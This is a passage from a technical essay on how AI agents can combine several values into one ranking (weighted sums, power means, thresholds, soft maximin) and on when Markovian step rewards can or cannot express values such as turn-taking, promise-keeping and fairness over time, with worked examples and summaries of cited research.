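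This approach is sensible for a designer with readable curves, because people can object to a particular step in a curve much more easily than to a neural network. It relies on people recognising their own reasoning, which some of them are still working out. Boerstler and colleagues fitted separate models to different sessions of the same participant, and these agreed on only about 80% of all possible pairs. Models fitted to different sessions of a simulated person who always followed a fixed rule agreed on 88%. Limited data therefore explains more than half of the disagreement, but the rest suggests that people changed how they decided from one session to the next. In the difficult pairs, participants also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that they found these decisions hard rather than that they were careless.

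The two-stage model treats some departures as errors. Cousins and colleagues describe their first three axioms as properties that many people would want their decisions to have, so the model keeps thresholds but removes order effects and circular preferences. Tallying, a heuristic they set out to represent, can nevertheless lead to circular preferences. A designer who wants to reproduce what people do would need a model that allows such preferences, while one who wants to help people decide as they would on reflection has a reason to exclude them.

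Forcing people to choose can also lead them to take shortcuts. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that when a person's priorities don't together settle a choice, the person may answer at random or fall back on one feature. In their simulations, such answers sometimes led to large errors in the learned preferences. Letting the simulated people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. With an "I can't decide" button, the interviewee who fell back on years of life could have answered more accurately.

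## Combining several values into one ranking

An agent that acts on several values at once also needs an aggregation function, such as the driver's rule 2x + y. Under that rule, a large enough fuel saving makes up for any loss of time. Someone who thinks nothing makes up for certain losses needs a different rule.

### Seven rules and three options

For an option that scores x on one value and y on another, these are the main candidates, each with the moral assumption behind it:

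- Weighted sum, ax + by: a large enough gain on one value makes up for any loss on the other, at a fixed rate.
- Strict priority, which compares x first and uses y only to break ties: no gain on the second value makes up for even the smallest loss on the first.
- Minimum threshold, where x must reach a level t and y decides among the options that reach it: the first value has priority up to t and no importance beyond it.
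- Product, x × y: doubling one score makes up for halving the other.
- Concave transform, f(x) + f(y), where the curve f gets flatter as scores rise: each extra unit of a value matters less than the one before.
- Power mean, ((x^p + y^p) / 2)^(1/p): for exponents p below 1, low scores deserve extra attention, and more of it the lower p is.
- Minimum, the lower of x and y: an option is only as good as its weakest side.

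Suppose an agent can choose among three options that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

| Rule | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.6x + 0.4y | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Strict priority to x | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| x at least 3, then highest y | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Concave transform, ln(x + 1) + ln(y + 1) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
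| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 |

No weighted sum picks the balanced option. If the weights are a and 1 − a, the two extreme options score 10a and 10(1 − a). These scores add up to 10, so the higher one is at least 5, while the balanced option scores 4. The threshold rule picks the balanced option here, but would pick (10, 0) with a threshold of 5.

The balanced option is a reasonable candidate because neither of the others beats it on both values. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, call the set of such unbeaten options the Pareto front. The convex coverage set is usually smaller, since it only has to include a best option for each possible weighted sum. The balanced option is on the Pareto front but need not be in the convex coverage set. If it scored (6, 6), it would rank first under equal weights.

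Whether this is a defect depends on whether we care about averages. An agent that flips a coin between the two extremes averages 5 on each value, which is better than the balanced option's 4. Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish between applying the aggregation function to average outcomes and applying it to each outcome before averaging. In their example, one commuter has a monthly travel budget and wants to be on time at least 75% of the time, while another cannot be late on any day. The minimum ranks the coin flip above the balanced option when applied to averages, with a score of 5, but gives it 0 when applied to each outcome. A hospital that relieved the pain of half its patients and respected the wishes of the other half might do well on both values on average, but every patient would have gone without one of them.

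### From the sum to the worst score

The power mean generalizes several of these rules. With p = 1, it is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the square root of the product, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. In the example, the balanced option ranks first when p is below about 0.76.

Economists use the power mean to combine the welfare of different people. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) explain that it covers every rule that meets a set of common requirements. For example, a state that is better for everyone must rank higher, and swapping people's welfare levels must not change the ranking. Which exponents are possible depends mostly on how far people's welfare can be measured and compared.

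A designer who combines scores for different values, rather than for different people, faces the same issue. As in the driver's choice, ranking by a weighted sum depends on the units of each score. Ranking by a product does not, because doubling every score for one value doubles every option's product and leaves the order unchanged. But it does depend on where the scale starts. If the designer adds 10 points to every score, the extremes have a product of 20 × 10 = 200 and the balanced option 14 × 14 = 196, so the balanced option loses. A product also fails with negative scores, since two bad scores of −10 multiply to 100. Using the minimum makes sense only if a 4 for fairness is as good as a 4 for efficiency. The requirement that all scores count alike is also less natural for values than for people, and a designer who drops it has to choose weights as well as an exponent.

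*Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) turns the power mean into a plain average by replacing each score t with (t^p − 1) / p, or with the logarithm of t if p is 0. With p = 0.5, for example, ranking options by the power mean is the same as ranking them by the sum of the square roots of their scores. An additive form can therefore express much more than a weighted sum of the original scores, as long as each value can have its own function. The minimum and maximum cannot be written as sums in this way, because each depends on a single score.

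### Why strict priority has no score

No function that gives each option a number can represent a strict priority order over continuous values. Suppose that fairness comes first, efficiency comes second, and a function U gives better options higher numbers. For every level x of fairness, an option with an efficiency of 1 is better than one with an efficiency of 0, so there is a gap between U(x, 0) and U(x, 1) that contains at least one fraction. At any higher level of fairness, both options beat both of those at x, so their gap lies entirely above the first and contains a different fraction. Every real number x would then have its own fraction, which is impossible because the real numbers, unlike the fractions, cannot be put in a numbered list.

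The economist Gérard Debreu proved that a ranking does have such a function if it covers every pair of options, is transitive and is continuous. Berdoz and Wattenhofer start from this theorem. Strict priority of fairness over efficiency is not continuous. An option with no efficiency beats one with a fairness of 5 and an efficiency of 10 if its own fairness is 5.001 or even 5.0001, but loses if its fairness is exactly 5.

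The problem disappears if the scores come in steps. If both values have whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the weighted sum 11x + y reproduces strict priority exactly. With steps of 0.01, the weight has to exceed 1,000. The weight then depends on how finely the designer measures fairness, not on how important fairness is. Finer measurement also makes ties on the first value rarer, until the second value hardly ever affects a choice. Few people who say that safety comes first would accept this, and a threshold is usually closer to what they mean.

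Designers can still build agents that respect an order of values in a particular environment. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that sets up the environment so that a learning agent is certain to learn behaviour aligned with several moral values while it pursues its own objective. In the paper's self-driving vehicle example, the vehicle behaves differently depending on the order of safety, achievement and comfort.

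### When a sum is justified

Debreu also worked out when a ranking can take the form f(x) + g(y) + h(z), with a separate function for each value. If at least three values matter and the ranking is continuous, the main condition is preferential independence, which means that when two options have the same levels of some values, their ranking doesn't depend on what those levels are.

A designer can test whether adding up a separate curve for each value could represent a person's ranking by asking the person to compare the same two options twice, changing only a value that the options share. Suppose one treatment gives a patient more time and another gives less time but more comfort. A doctor might prefer the first if the patient has agreed to both treatments, and the second if the patient has refused both. The trade-off between survival and comfort would then depend on autonomy, and no sum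 of three curves could represent the doctor's ranking. Asking for an exact trade-off, such as how many weeks of life a given amount of pain relief is worth, is a better test because the answer can change even if the preferred treatment stays the same.

With only two values there is no third to vary, so the designer needs four questions. Suppose a driver gives these answers:

| | Low fuel use | High fuel use |
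|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 6 extra minutes are worth it to save 1 litre | 6 extra minutes are worth it to save 2 litres |
| Long trip | 9 extra minutes are worth it to save 1 litre | ? |

If the ranking is a sum of one curve for time and one for fuel, the missing answer must be that 9 extra minutes is the most the driver would accept to save 2 litres. A clearly different answer rules out every such sum. Consistent answers support a sum of curves, but they support a weighted sum only if the exchange rate between time and fuel is the same everywhere, and this driver's answers already show that it isn't.

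Adding up scores requires a stronger condition when outcomes are uncertain. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) calls it additive independence, and a designer can test it by asking people to choose between two coin flips. The first leads to scores on two values of (10, 10) or (0, 0), and the second to (10, 0) or (0, 10). In both flips, each value has an even chance of scoring 10 or 0, so anyone whose utility is a sum must be indifferent between them. People will prefer the first flip if they think one value is worth little without the other, and the second if they mainly want to avoid ending up with nothing.

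If a person is not indifferent, the designer may need only one extra term. Suppose that preferences between gambles on one value do not depend on the level of the other. With scores u and v rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the utility then has the form

k₁u + k₂v + (1 − k₁ − k₂)uv

With k₁ and k₂ both at 0.2, the balanced option ranks first, scoring 0.256 against 0.2 for each of the two extremes. A positive last term means that the values reinforce each other, and a negative one means that each can substitute for the other.

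In their 2026 study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a weighted sum with no negative weights, without running tests of this kind. They acknowledge that this assumption is strict and limits the value systems their model can represent.

### Recovering weights from behaviour

The same study tested whether a computer can work out an agent's weights from its actions. The method starts with guessed weights and calculates how an agent with those weights would behave. It compares how often this agent and the observed one take each action in each situation, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the method the simulated agents' exact frequencies, which someone observing real people would have to estimate from a limited number of trips.

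These are some of the results with alignment functions that the computer had also learned. The last column shows how often the recovered weights ranked random pairs of trajectories correctly.

| | True weights | Recovered weights | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (professionalism, proximity) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Driver A (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
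| Driver B | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| Driver C | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

For firefighters, all the recovered weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones. The recovered weights for driver C were badly wrong, but they led to the same choice of routes. The average trip scored −6.798 for sustainability and −4.819 for efficiency under the true weights, and −6.795 and −4.817 under the recovered ones. The researchers attribute this to the correlation between the two values. Cars burn less fuel on faster roads, so a driver who cares only about time and one who also cares about fuel often take the same route.

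Two other differences between the environments probably contributed. The simulated firefighters sometimes chose actions that were not the best, but chose worse actions less often, which gave the method information about how much better some actions were than others, whereas the drivers always took their best route. The same route is also best for a whole range of weights, as the highway was for every efficiency weight below 2.67 in the earlier example.

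Anyone who reads the recovered weights as a description of driver C will wrongly conclude that this person cares about sustainability. The weights will also mislead an agent if the correlation breaks down, for example on a new road that is fast but burns a lot of fuel. With comfort unchanged, an agent using these weights would give up one unit of efficiency for a little over three units of sustainability, which the real driver would never do. Asking the driver to compare two imaginary routes, one faster and the other more economical, would reveal the error.

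### Learning the exponent

If the designer doesn't know how much priority the lowest score should have, a computer can also learn this. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how to recover the weights and exponent of a power mean from a policymaker's past decisions. The paper's power mean combines benefits to different people, but the mathematics is the same for positive scores on different values.

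This example shows how to tell the exponent and the weights apart. Suppose we ask someone which value of z makes (z, z) exactly as good as (10, 1). If both scores have equal weight, an answer of 5.5 fits the average, 3.2 fits the product and 1 fits the minimum. But 3.2 also fits a weighted sum that gives the first score a weight of 24%. Asking the same question about (1, 10) distinguishes the two, because the answer would again be 3.2 under the product but 7.8 under the weighted sum.

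Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to d log d, where d is the number of scores to combine. If the weights are known, it grows only with log d. Random errors increase the number by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the share of comparisons that are wrong. The factor is about 1.6 if a tenth of the comparisons are wrong and 4 if a quarter are.

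Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with data from a US nonprofit that distributes donated food. An earlier project had modelled how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, judged each possible recipient. The researchers chose an exponent and weights themselves, simulated the resulting decisions, and tried to recover both by fitting weights for each of many exponents. The recovered weights came closer to the true ones with more data and less noise.

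The exponent was harder to recover from comparisons when its true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62. The researchers suggest this is because changing a negative exponent affects the function's fit less than changing a positive one. This matters because negative exponents are the ones that express strong concern for the lowest score.

The simulated policymaker always followed a power mean, so the experiment could not show what happens when a policymaker uses a different rule. Pardeshi and colleagues argue that restricting the method to this family reduces the danger of learning from a wrong model, because reasonable axioms support power means. That argument is weak for a policymaker who insists on a minimum level and ignores anything above it. No power mean has such a threshold, and the method would return the closest fit without any warning.

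### Tests of soft maximin

A strict minimum ignores everything except the lowest score. Soft maximin rules give low scores most of the weight but still count the others. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, do this by transforming each score and adding up the results. Their most successful curve, called SFELLA, is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

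The curve weights losses far more heavily than gains. A gain of about 4.6 on one value offsets a loss of 1 on another, but a loss of 2 requires a gain of about 594, and a loss of 3 requires about 194 million. The units therefore matter even more than in a weighted sum, because recording a harm as 2 instead of 1 makes it practically impossible to outweigh.

A flattening curve doesn't guarantee a preference for balance. Another of their curves, x + 1 − exp(−x), is almost straight for large scores. It ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4), with totals of 11.0 and 9.96.

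*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a different kind of smooth rule. It averages the scores after giving each score s a weight of exp(αs), which approximates the maximum when α is large. With a minus sign before α, the formula approximates the minimum, but it can then penalise an improvement, which the curves of Smith and colleagues never do. For example, if α is 1, (4, 5) scores 4.27 and (4, 10) scores only 4.01, because the higher second score loses nearly all its weight.

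Smith and colleagues trained agents in four simple grid worlds. In one, an agent has to deliver bottles without leaving broken ones on the floor. In another, called Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way without getting the box stuck in a corner. Each agent received one score for completing the task and another for avoiding side effects. They compared SFELLA with a plain sum of these two scores and with an earlier method that puts avoiding side effects first up to a threshold. They judged the agents' behaviour by a third score that the agents never received.

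The table shows the scores after training. The last column comes from a further test in which the researchers multiplied the side-effect scores by 100.

| | SFELLA | Threshold | Plain sum | Sum, side effects × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 36.0 | 36.0 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 43.0 | 43.0 | 25.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | 4.4 | 40.0 | −4.0 | 40.0 |

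SFELLA matched the threshold method in three worlds and learned faster there. In the world with breakable bottles, its average score during training was 6.5, compared with 1.8 for the threshold method. The threshold method's agents sometimes stopped doing anything useful because every action seemed to risk missing the threshold. SFELLA did badly in Sokoban, where its average score was equivalent to solving the puzzle carefully in 19 of 100 runs. Changing the scale of the scores had mixed effects. When the researchers rescaled the side-effect scores, SFELLA did better than the threshold method in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2.

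The last column weakens the case for a non-linear rule in these worlds. Multiplying the side-effect scores by 100 gives them 100 times the weight, and with that weight a plain sum did as well as the best method in every world. The original sum failed because its weights were wrong. But a designer would have to know the right weight in advance, and the threshold method needed no such adjustment because its developers had already tuned it to these tasks.

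A second group of tests gives better evidence for non-linear rules. An agent had to collect food and drink from different places, and its supply of each shrank while it was away from that source. The agent that used a plain sum settled on one resource. SFELLA and an older method called MORE, which uses the curve −exp(−x), both moved between the two. The researchers then added gold, which the agent never lost. When gold was worth 16 times its original value, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it and MORE spent 40, while SFELLA ended up with slightly less food and drink. MORE's curve levels off at zero, so even a very large gain adds almost nothing.

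### The choice between linear and non-linear rules

One advantage of weighted sums over neural networks is that people can read the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that a neural aggregation function would seriously harm the interpretability of their approach, and they suggest context-dependent weights as an alternative. But readable weights can still be wrong, as driver C's weights show.

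The weighted sum's smaller need for data is also an advantage mainly over neural networks. A power mean adds only one number to learn, and a product adds none, so a designer can try either without collecting much more data.

Ease of optimisation is a stronger reason to use a weighted sum. An agent can combine the scores at every step and use any standard learning method, which is generally not possible with a non-linear rule. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) maximises the minimum by adding a search over weights to the usual learning process. In the three-option example, this search would end at equal weights, where the two extremes tie at 5, and the agent would flip a coin between them. This would make the lowest average score as high as possible, but someone who wanted the balanced option every time would need another method.

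Some rules that look non-linear can produce rankings close to those of a weighted sum. *ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks actions on six values, including fairness and curiosity, by comparing every pair of actions on each value. An S-shaped curve turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the system adds these numbers using the user's weights. But the scores of two actions can't differ by much more than 1, and the curve is nearly straight over that range, so the ranking is close to that of a weighted sum. In a study with 40 people, the system matched their choices better than several large language models did, which is evidence for the system as a whole rather than for its aggregation function. The weights come from asking people to rate how important each value is in their daily lives, the kind of question that the civil service manual warns against.

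Thresholds and diminishing returns are more clearly useful where experts already think in those terms. In brachytherapy, doctors place a radiation source in or near a tumour and must protect the surrounding organs. *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets doctors set a desired target and a strict limit for each objective. A curve for each objective then represents how useful different levels are.

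Chen and colleagues' method does not require knowing how the doctor weighs the objectives. It first finds many good treatment plans, then selects a small set that contains a nearly optimal plan for every plausible set of weights. It chooses the set to minimize how far it can fall short of the full collection of plans under any of those weights. For one real patient with cervical cancer, the set included a plan that was at least as good as the recorded one on every objective and better on at least one. In other applications, such as engineering design, five options kept over 99% of the usefulness of the full collection. Usefulness and targets both come from the same curves, so the percentage is little evidence of whether the curves match what doctors want.

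In the three-option example, a designer unsure about the aggregation function could likewise show all three options to the person concerned. This works for a doctor who has time to compare five plans, but a self-driving vehicle has to choose by itself, so its designer must decide beforehand whether (4, 4) is better than (10, 0).

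## Adding up value over time

Like most learning methods for AI agents, that of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues scores a trajectory by adding up rewards for its single steps:

A(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …

Researchers call a reward function Markovian if it depends only on the current situation, or state, s and the action a that the agent takes in it. Designers can multiply each reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1, once for every step that has passed, so that later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

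Such a sum assumes that an action in a given state is worth the same whatever happened earlier. This is true of fuel consumption, since a litre burned early in a trip does as much harm as one burned later, but not of promise-keeping, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what was promised.

### Taking turns

Suppose an agent twice chooses whether to serve person A or person B, in a situation that never changes. Someone who values taking turns prefers AB (first A, then B) to both AA and BB. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for serving each person, then:

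- AB beats AA only if r(A) + r(B) > 2r(A), so r(B) must be greater than r(A).
- AB beats BB only if r(A) + r(B) > 2r(B), so r(A) must be greater than r(B).

The total for AB cannot exceed the totals for both AA and BB, because it is their average. Discounting the second round does not help, because AB would still need r(B) > r(A) to exceed AA and r(A) > r(B) to exceed BB.

Letting the rewards depend on the round helps only a little. The agent could earn a point for serving A in the first round and a point for serving B in the second, which puts AB on top. But people who value taking turns usually don't mind who goes first, so AB and BA should both beat AA and BB. No choice of rewards can achieve this, because the totals for AB and BA always add up to the same number as the totals for AA and BB.

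The repair is to include in the state whom the agent served last:

| Served last | Reward for serving A | Reward for serving B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

Now AB and BA score 1, and AA and BB score 0. The simulated firefighters already had this kind of memory, because the state included how well they knew the building.

The drawback is that every situation now comes in three versions, and a learning method needs examples of each. The memory may also be too short. If there is a third person, C, the agent can follow the sequence ABABAB and earn a point at every step after the first, although C gets nothing. The agent could instead remember everyone who has had a turn in the current round. For n people, this requires 2ⁿ − 1 memory states, which is 7 for three people and 1,023 for ten.

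### Promises and limits on harm

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three things a designer might want a Markovian reward function to capture: which policies are best, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. It proves that for each of the three, there are cases that no Markovian reward function can capture.

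One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that use each action exactly once. Promise-keeping has the same structure. Suppose an agent first promises to deliver a parcel on Monday or on Tuesday, and later chooses the day in a state that doesn't record the promise. Either promise is acceptable as long as the agent keeps it. The values of the two policies that keep the promise add up to the same total as the values of the two that break it, so if both promise-keeping policies are optimal, both promise-breaking policies are too.

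The theorem assumes a finite environment, policies and rewards without randomness, and a discount factor that comes with the environment. It also assumes that policies are compared by their expected total reward from the starting state, and it doesn't cover how the agent learns. Under these assumptions, Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or reports that there is none. They tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable function, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because the sets were random rather than based on human values, the tests don't show how often designers will run into the problem. The algorithm also requires a complete model of the environment, and a value that has a suitable reward function in each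 of two environments may have none that works in both.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, determined exactly which preferences a sum of step rewards can represent. They start from a person's preferences between histories, including gambles that lead to different histories with given probabilities. Four of their five axioms are the standard ones for rational choice under uncertainty:

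- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth concerns time. If an event t comes before two possible futures, it may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), but may not reverse it. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount factor γ, both depending only on the current step, such that

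u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where u is the value of a history and h is whatever comes after t.

Taking turns violates the fifth axiom because serving B is better than serving A once A has been served, and worse once B has. A designer can test for this by asking people to compare the same two futures after different pasts. If their preference reverses, the state is missing information about the past that affects their preference.

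Limits on average harm violate independence instead. Suppose a hospital wants to do as much good as possible while keeping average harm at or below 2.

| | Benefit | Harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Treatment B | 10 | 3 | No |
| Treatment C | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 5 | 2 | Yes |

The hospital prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C. No step reward can represent these preferences, no matter how much the agent remembers about a patient, because whether B is acceptable depends on the treatment other patients receive.

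### Perseverance and different time horizons

Adding up values can also fail when each value on its own can be expressed exactly as a sum of step rewards. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, since its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9.

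| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table and plays again, so it ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. The theorem requires the combined preferences to satisfy the four standard axioms, to be indifferent between options whenever every objective is, and to rank tomorrow's options today as they will rank them tomorrow. It also requires the method of combining objectives to work for any set of them and to give each one some influence. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the axioms and the indifference condition imply a weighted sum of the objectives. Consistency over time then requires the sum to have the same discount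 factor as each objective in it, which is impossible if the objectives have different ones.

The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. Tomorrow, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working forever is then worth 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. It needs to store only one extra number per objective.

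But this lets the first day's preferences override all later ones. Someone who makes a resolution wants that, but it is hard to justify for an agent that will serve several generations. Pitis suggests letting the old weights fade gradually, which preserves most of the benefit for the first decision-maker. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid the conflict by allowing only one discount factor for all values, so their model cannot represent someone who cares about comfort mainly today and about sustainability for decades.

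### Caution and keeping options open

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study when a Markovian reward function can rank all policies correctly. This is harder than making one particular policy the best, which some reward function can always do if the policy uses no memory or randomness. Skalse and Abate argue that the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best one.

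Their first theorem concerns rules that combine the average totals of several rewards. A single Markovian reward can replace such a rule only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Strict priority, thresholds and the minimum don't meet this condition, except in trivial cases such as when one reward is always the lowest.

The second theorem concerns caution. A cautious person may prefer a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, and taking the square root of the total represents this preference (2.24 against 1.66). Skalse and Abate prove that no new reward function has totals that are the square roots of the old ones. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals can differ only by a change of unit and an added constant.

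This is because a cautious choice depends on what the agent has already gained. Someone who already has 100 points would accept the same gamble under the square-root rule, because its average value is 10.27, compared with 10.25 for the certain gain. A Markovian reward has no record of the 100 points. The theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, but the restriction may disappear in a particular environment. For example, if only one path leads to each state, the state determines the whole past.

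The third theorem concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate use the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". An agent can obey this without ever going back. A doctor who wants to keep a patient's later choices open has a similar aim.

For any one environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward function that penalises every state the agent cannot return from. But no single function does this correctly in all environments. For example, a penalty for crossing a one-way bridge becomes wrong when someone builds a second bridge in the other direction. The designer would then have to recalculate the penalties or give the function a map of the environment as an input.

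### Choosing what to remember

When a value depends on the past, the first fix is to add the relevant history to the state. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes two plans for splitting 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. The other sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan, so a function that uses only the final totals scores the plans equally. But under the first plan, the gap between the countries is 20,000 doses after one month, 40,000 after two and 20,000 after three. A designer who cares about these gaps has to decide when to measure fairness as well as how.

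Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can track how well each person is doing if and only if that measure takes a finite number of values and a machine with a fixed number of states can work out the current value. Keeping track of whose turn it is meets this condition. Keeping a running total of what each person has received meets it only if the process is certain to end, and even then the memory may be large. For example, when an agent shares out 24 doughnuts among three children, there are 2,925 possible combinations of running totals.

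In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) tested agents that repeatedly gave two items to members of a group of ten, two of whom consistently benefited more than most. An agent that kept complete running totals of each member's benefits learned to share fairly over periods of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than an agent without memory. Agents that multiplied the old totals by a factor such as 0.99 before adding each new benefit learned to share fairly over long periods too. With a factor of 0.99, a past benefit loses half its weight after about 69 steps, and the totals can never grow beyond 100 times the largest single benefit.

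This makes learning easier, but it also changes what fairness means. Kumar and Yeoh describe Alice, who receives everything for ten steps before Bob arrives. An agent with complete totals would then favour Bob until he caught up, which they consider potentially unfair to Alice. But if Bob had been there all along and received nothing, many people would want the agent to make up for it. The totals are the same in both cases, so neither forgetting nor remembering them can be right for both, and the agent also needs to record who was present.

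A reward machine makes such a memory explicit. It is a small diagram of states, with rules for moving between them and rewards that depend on the current one. For promise-keeping, it could work like this:

1. The machine starts in the state "nothing owed".
2. When the agent makes a promise, the machine moves to "delivery owed".
3. If the agent delivers on time, it earns 1 point and the machine returns to "nothing owed".
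4. If the deadline passes first, the agent loses 5 points and the machine returns to "nothing owed".

The learning method treats each combination of environment state and machine state as one state, so the rewards are Markovian again. Because the machine's rules are known, the method of Alamdari and colleagues can also calculate the reward the agent would have received after each real step if it had remembered something different, and learn from that. In their simulations of a doughnut shop and a bank, this led to fairer results than other ways of using memory.

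Designers can also write the requirement as a formula in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, as in "always, if the agent makes a promise, it eventually delivers". For trajectories of finite length, a program can translate such a formula into a machine. The formula is only true or false, so one broken promise counts the same as ten unless the designer adds scores. "Eventually" also needs a deadline, or an agent can postpone delivery until the very end. Linear temporal logic, the common version, describes only what happens along one trajectory. "Always able to return" requires a branching version such as computation tree logic, which can state that some path back exists.

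The third repair is a function that scores the whole trajectory at once. It could be a formula, such as the smaller of the two people's final totals, or a neural network that processes the steps in order. The designer then doesn't have to decide in advance what to remember. But the agent still needs information about the relevant past when it acts, and if the score arrives only at the end, the agent will find it hard to learn which steps contributed to it.

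A compromise is to keep several sums of step rewards and restrict the values they may take. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markovian rewards together can always single out a chosen set of deterministic policies. For example, if serving A earns one reward and serving B earns another, requiring a total of at least 1 on each accepts AB and BA and rejects AA and BB.

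### Each step, each outcome or the average

Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish between applying a non-linear function to each outcome and to the average outcome. When rewards arrive over time, the function can also apply to each step. Suppose an agent shares out food between A and B over two days, and fairness is the smaller of their two shares. It has three plans:

- Split: each person gets 1 portion every day.
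- Alternate: A gets 4 portions on the first day and B gets 4 on the second.
- Coin toss: one person, chosen at random, gets 5 portions on both days and the other gets nothing.

| Where the minimum applies | Split | Alternate | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| To each day, then add up the days | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| To each outcome's two-day totals, then average | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| To the average two-day totals | 2 | 4 | 5 |

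Each row has a different winner, although all three use the same definition of fairness. With a weighted sum, the three calculations would always agree, which is why *AETDICE* (2026) can reduce the linear case to a single step reward.

Applying the function to each day suits food that people cannot store. According to *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), this option is appropriate when a combination of rewards matters at the moment it occurs, for example because it is dangerous. Applying the function to each outcome suits medical treatment. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) points out that a patient cares about their own balance of cure and side effects, not the average patient's. The average matters more when the process repeats. If the agent tossed a new coin every two days for a year, A and B would probably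 end up with similar amounts.

The difference can be extreme. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a policy that averages 50% more than another policy on both objectives but has a utility of zero every time.

Only the first option keeps the rewards Markovian. Standard learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) explains that this equation fails when a non-linear function applies to the total for each outcome, because the value of the whole no longer equals the value of the past plus that of the future. Under the alternating plan, serving B on the second day is worth 4 if A ate on the first day and nothing if B did. Adding the running totals to the state solves this problem.

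### Is a rich enough state always sufficient?

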